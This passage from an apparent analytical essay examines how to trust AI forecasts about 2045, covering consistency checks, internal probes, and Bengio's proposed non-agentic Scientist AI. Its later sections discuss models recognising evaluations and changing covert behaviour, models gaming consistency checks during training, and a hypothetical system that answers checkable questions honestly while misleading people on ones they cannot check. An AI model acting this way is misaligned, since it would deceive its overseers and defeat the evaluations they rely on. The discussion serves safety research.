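$$P(X)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z)$$

These correspond to the two routes the Scientist AI's Predictor can take to an answer. For the two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two routes' answers differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Within every model, the size of this gap correlated with the error in the direct answer, at 0.40 to 0.62. Some of this correlation is automatic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

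A large gap is therefore a good reason to distrust an answer, but it doesn't show which route went wrong. Breaking the question into cases gave the more accurate answer less than half the time in each of the seven models.

### Why consistent answers can still be wrong

A forecaster who answers 50% to every question gives opposite outcomes probabilities that correctly add up to 100%, but fails the conditional rule, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%. More elaborate mistakes can pass every check. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. Likewise, an AI world model that doesn't account for how a chemical does harm could give a 2% chance of harm and a 98% chance of none, and keep all its related answers consistent with those numbers.

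Checking a model's answers against the rules of probability only tests whether they are consistent with each other. Energy conservation is a stronger check because it is a fact about the world. Yet even energy conservation did little to correct the learned model ACE's response to carbon dioxide.

Training can weaken the check further. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor's training to penalize inconsistent probabilities. This may well improve its answers, but it also makes consistency a tuning target, as past warming was for the Max Planck model. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on consistency might learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting better.

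The main advantage of consistency checks is that they work at any time horizon. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about stock returns on single days two, five and ten years ahead. Inconsistencies in its answers would have given a trader a guaranteed profit of 0.7 to 0.8% of the stake, compared with 0.2% for the next day. Today, a planner could run such checks on an AI's answers about 2045 and discard the ones that fail, though the answers that pass would still need other support.

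### Evidence from inside the model

Climate scientists trust a projection more when they know which process produces it and have tested that process separately. Researchers can look for similar evidence inside a language model by training a probe, a simple formula for estimating a piece of information from the network's internal numbers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to distinguish prompts used in tests from prompts typical of ordinary use. In all six models, the best probe scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the models' internal numbers contained information about whether a prompt came from a test.

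A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, though. To learn whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the information inside the model and see whether the answers change. Probes also need labeled examples, so training one to separate true claims from false ones requires claims that somebody has already checked. Applying that probe to claims about 2045 would require another bridging premise, that the model represents truth in the same way for those claims as for the checked ones.

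The Scientist AI's explanations should be easier to inspect because they are in ordinary language, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network might still hold beliefs that never appear in them. Inspection seems most useful for finding bad reasons, such as repeating a crowd's forecast. If the explanation is instead a sensible causal theory, people still have to judge whether it will hold in 2045, much as physicists have to judge a cloud formula.

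### Models that can recognize a test

CESM2 used the same equations to simulate the ice age and the year 2100, but a language model's answer depends on everything in the prompt, including signs that the prompt is a test.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute, which asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. The newer model, Opus 4.6, identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for its predecessor. It mentioned the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%, so not mentioning a test is poor evidence that a model hasn't recognised one. A detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model mistakes ordinary use for a test. Recognising a test can also affect behaviour. In another experiment the paper cites, adding or removing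 reasoning about being tested changed how often a model took covert actions.

Bengio answers that a system without goals would have no motive to behave differently in a test. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes the Scientist AI as having no lasting goals and no awareness of its own situation. In the later paper, Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor "disinterested" because its training does not reward it for the effects of its answers. Even if it predicts that an answer will lead people to shut it down, it gains nothing by changing the answer.

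This reply assumes that developers keep every such reward out of training. They could let one in by accident, for example by training several versions and keeping the one whose released answers had the best effects. The reply also assumes that goals don't arise by chance. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous Predictors are rare among those that fit the data equally well, and that there is no particular reason to expect training to favour them. If one in a billion were dangerous and training made them a thousand times more common, the risk would be one in a million. Nobody has measured either number for a real system, and the 2025 paper accepts that goals could emerge unintentionally.

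Even if both assumptions hold, a system with no motive to answer test questions differently may still do so because it has learned more from questions like them. Developers can reduce this problem by scoring the system on questions that real users ask, so that tests look like ordinary use. But they can't hide whether a question is about next month or 2045, because the date is part of the question. A system that did have a reason to mislead people could build an excellent record by answering every checkable question honestly, and mislead them only about the answers they can't check.
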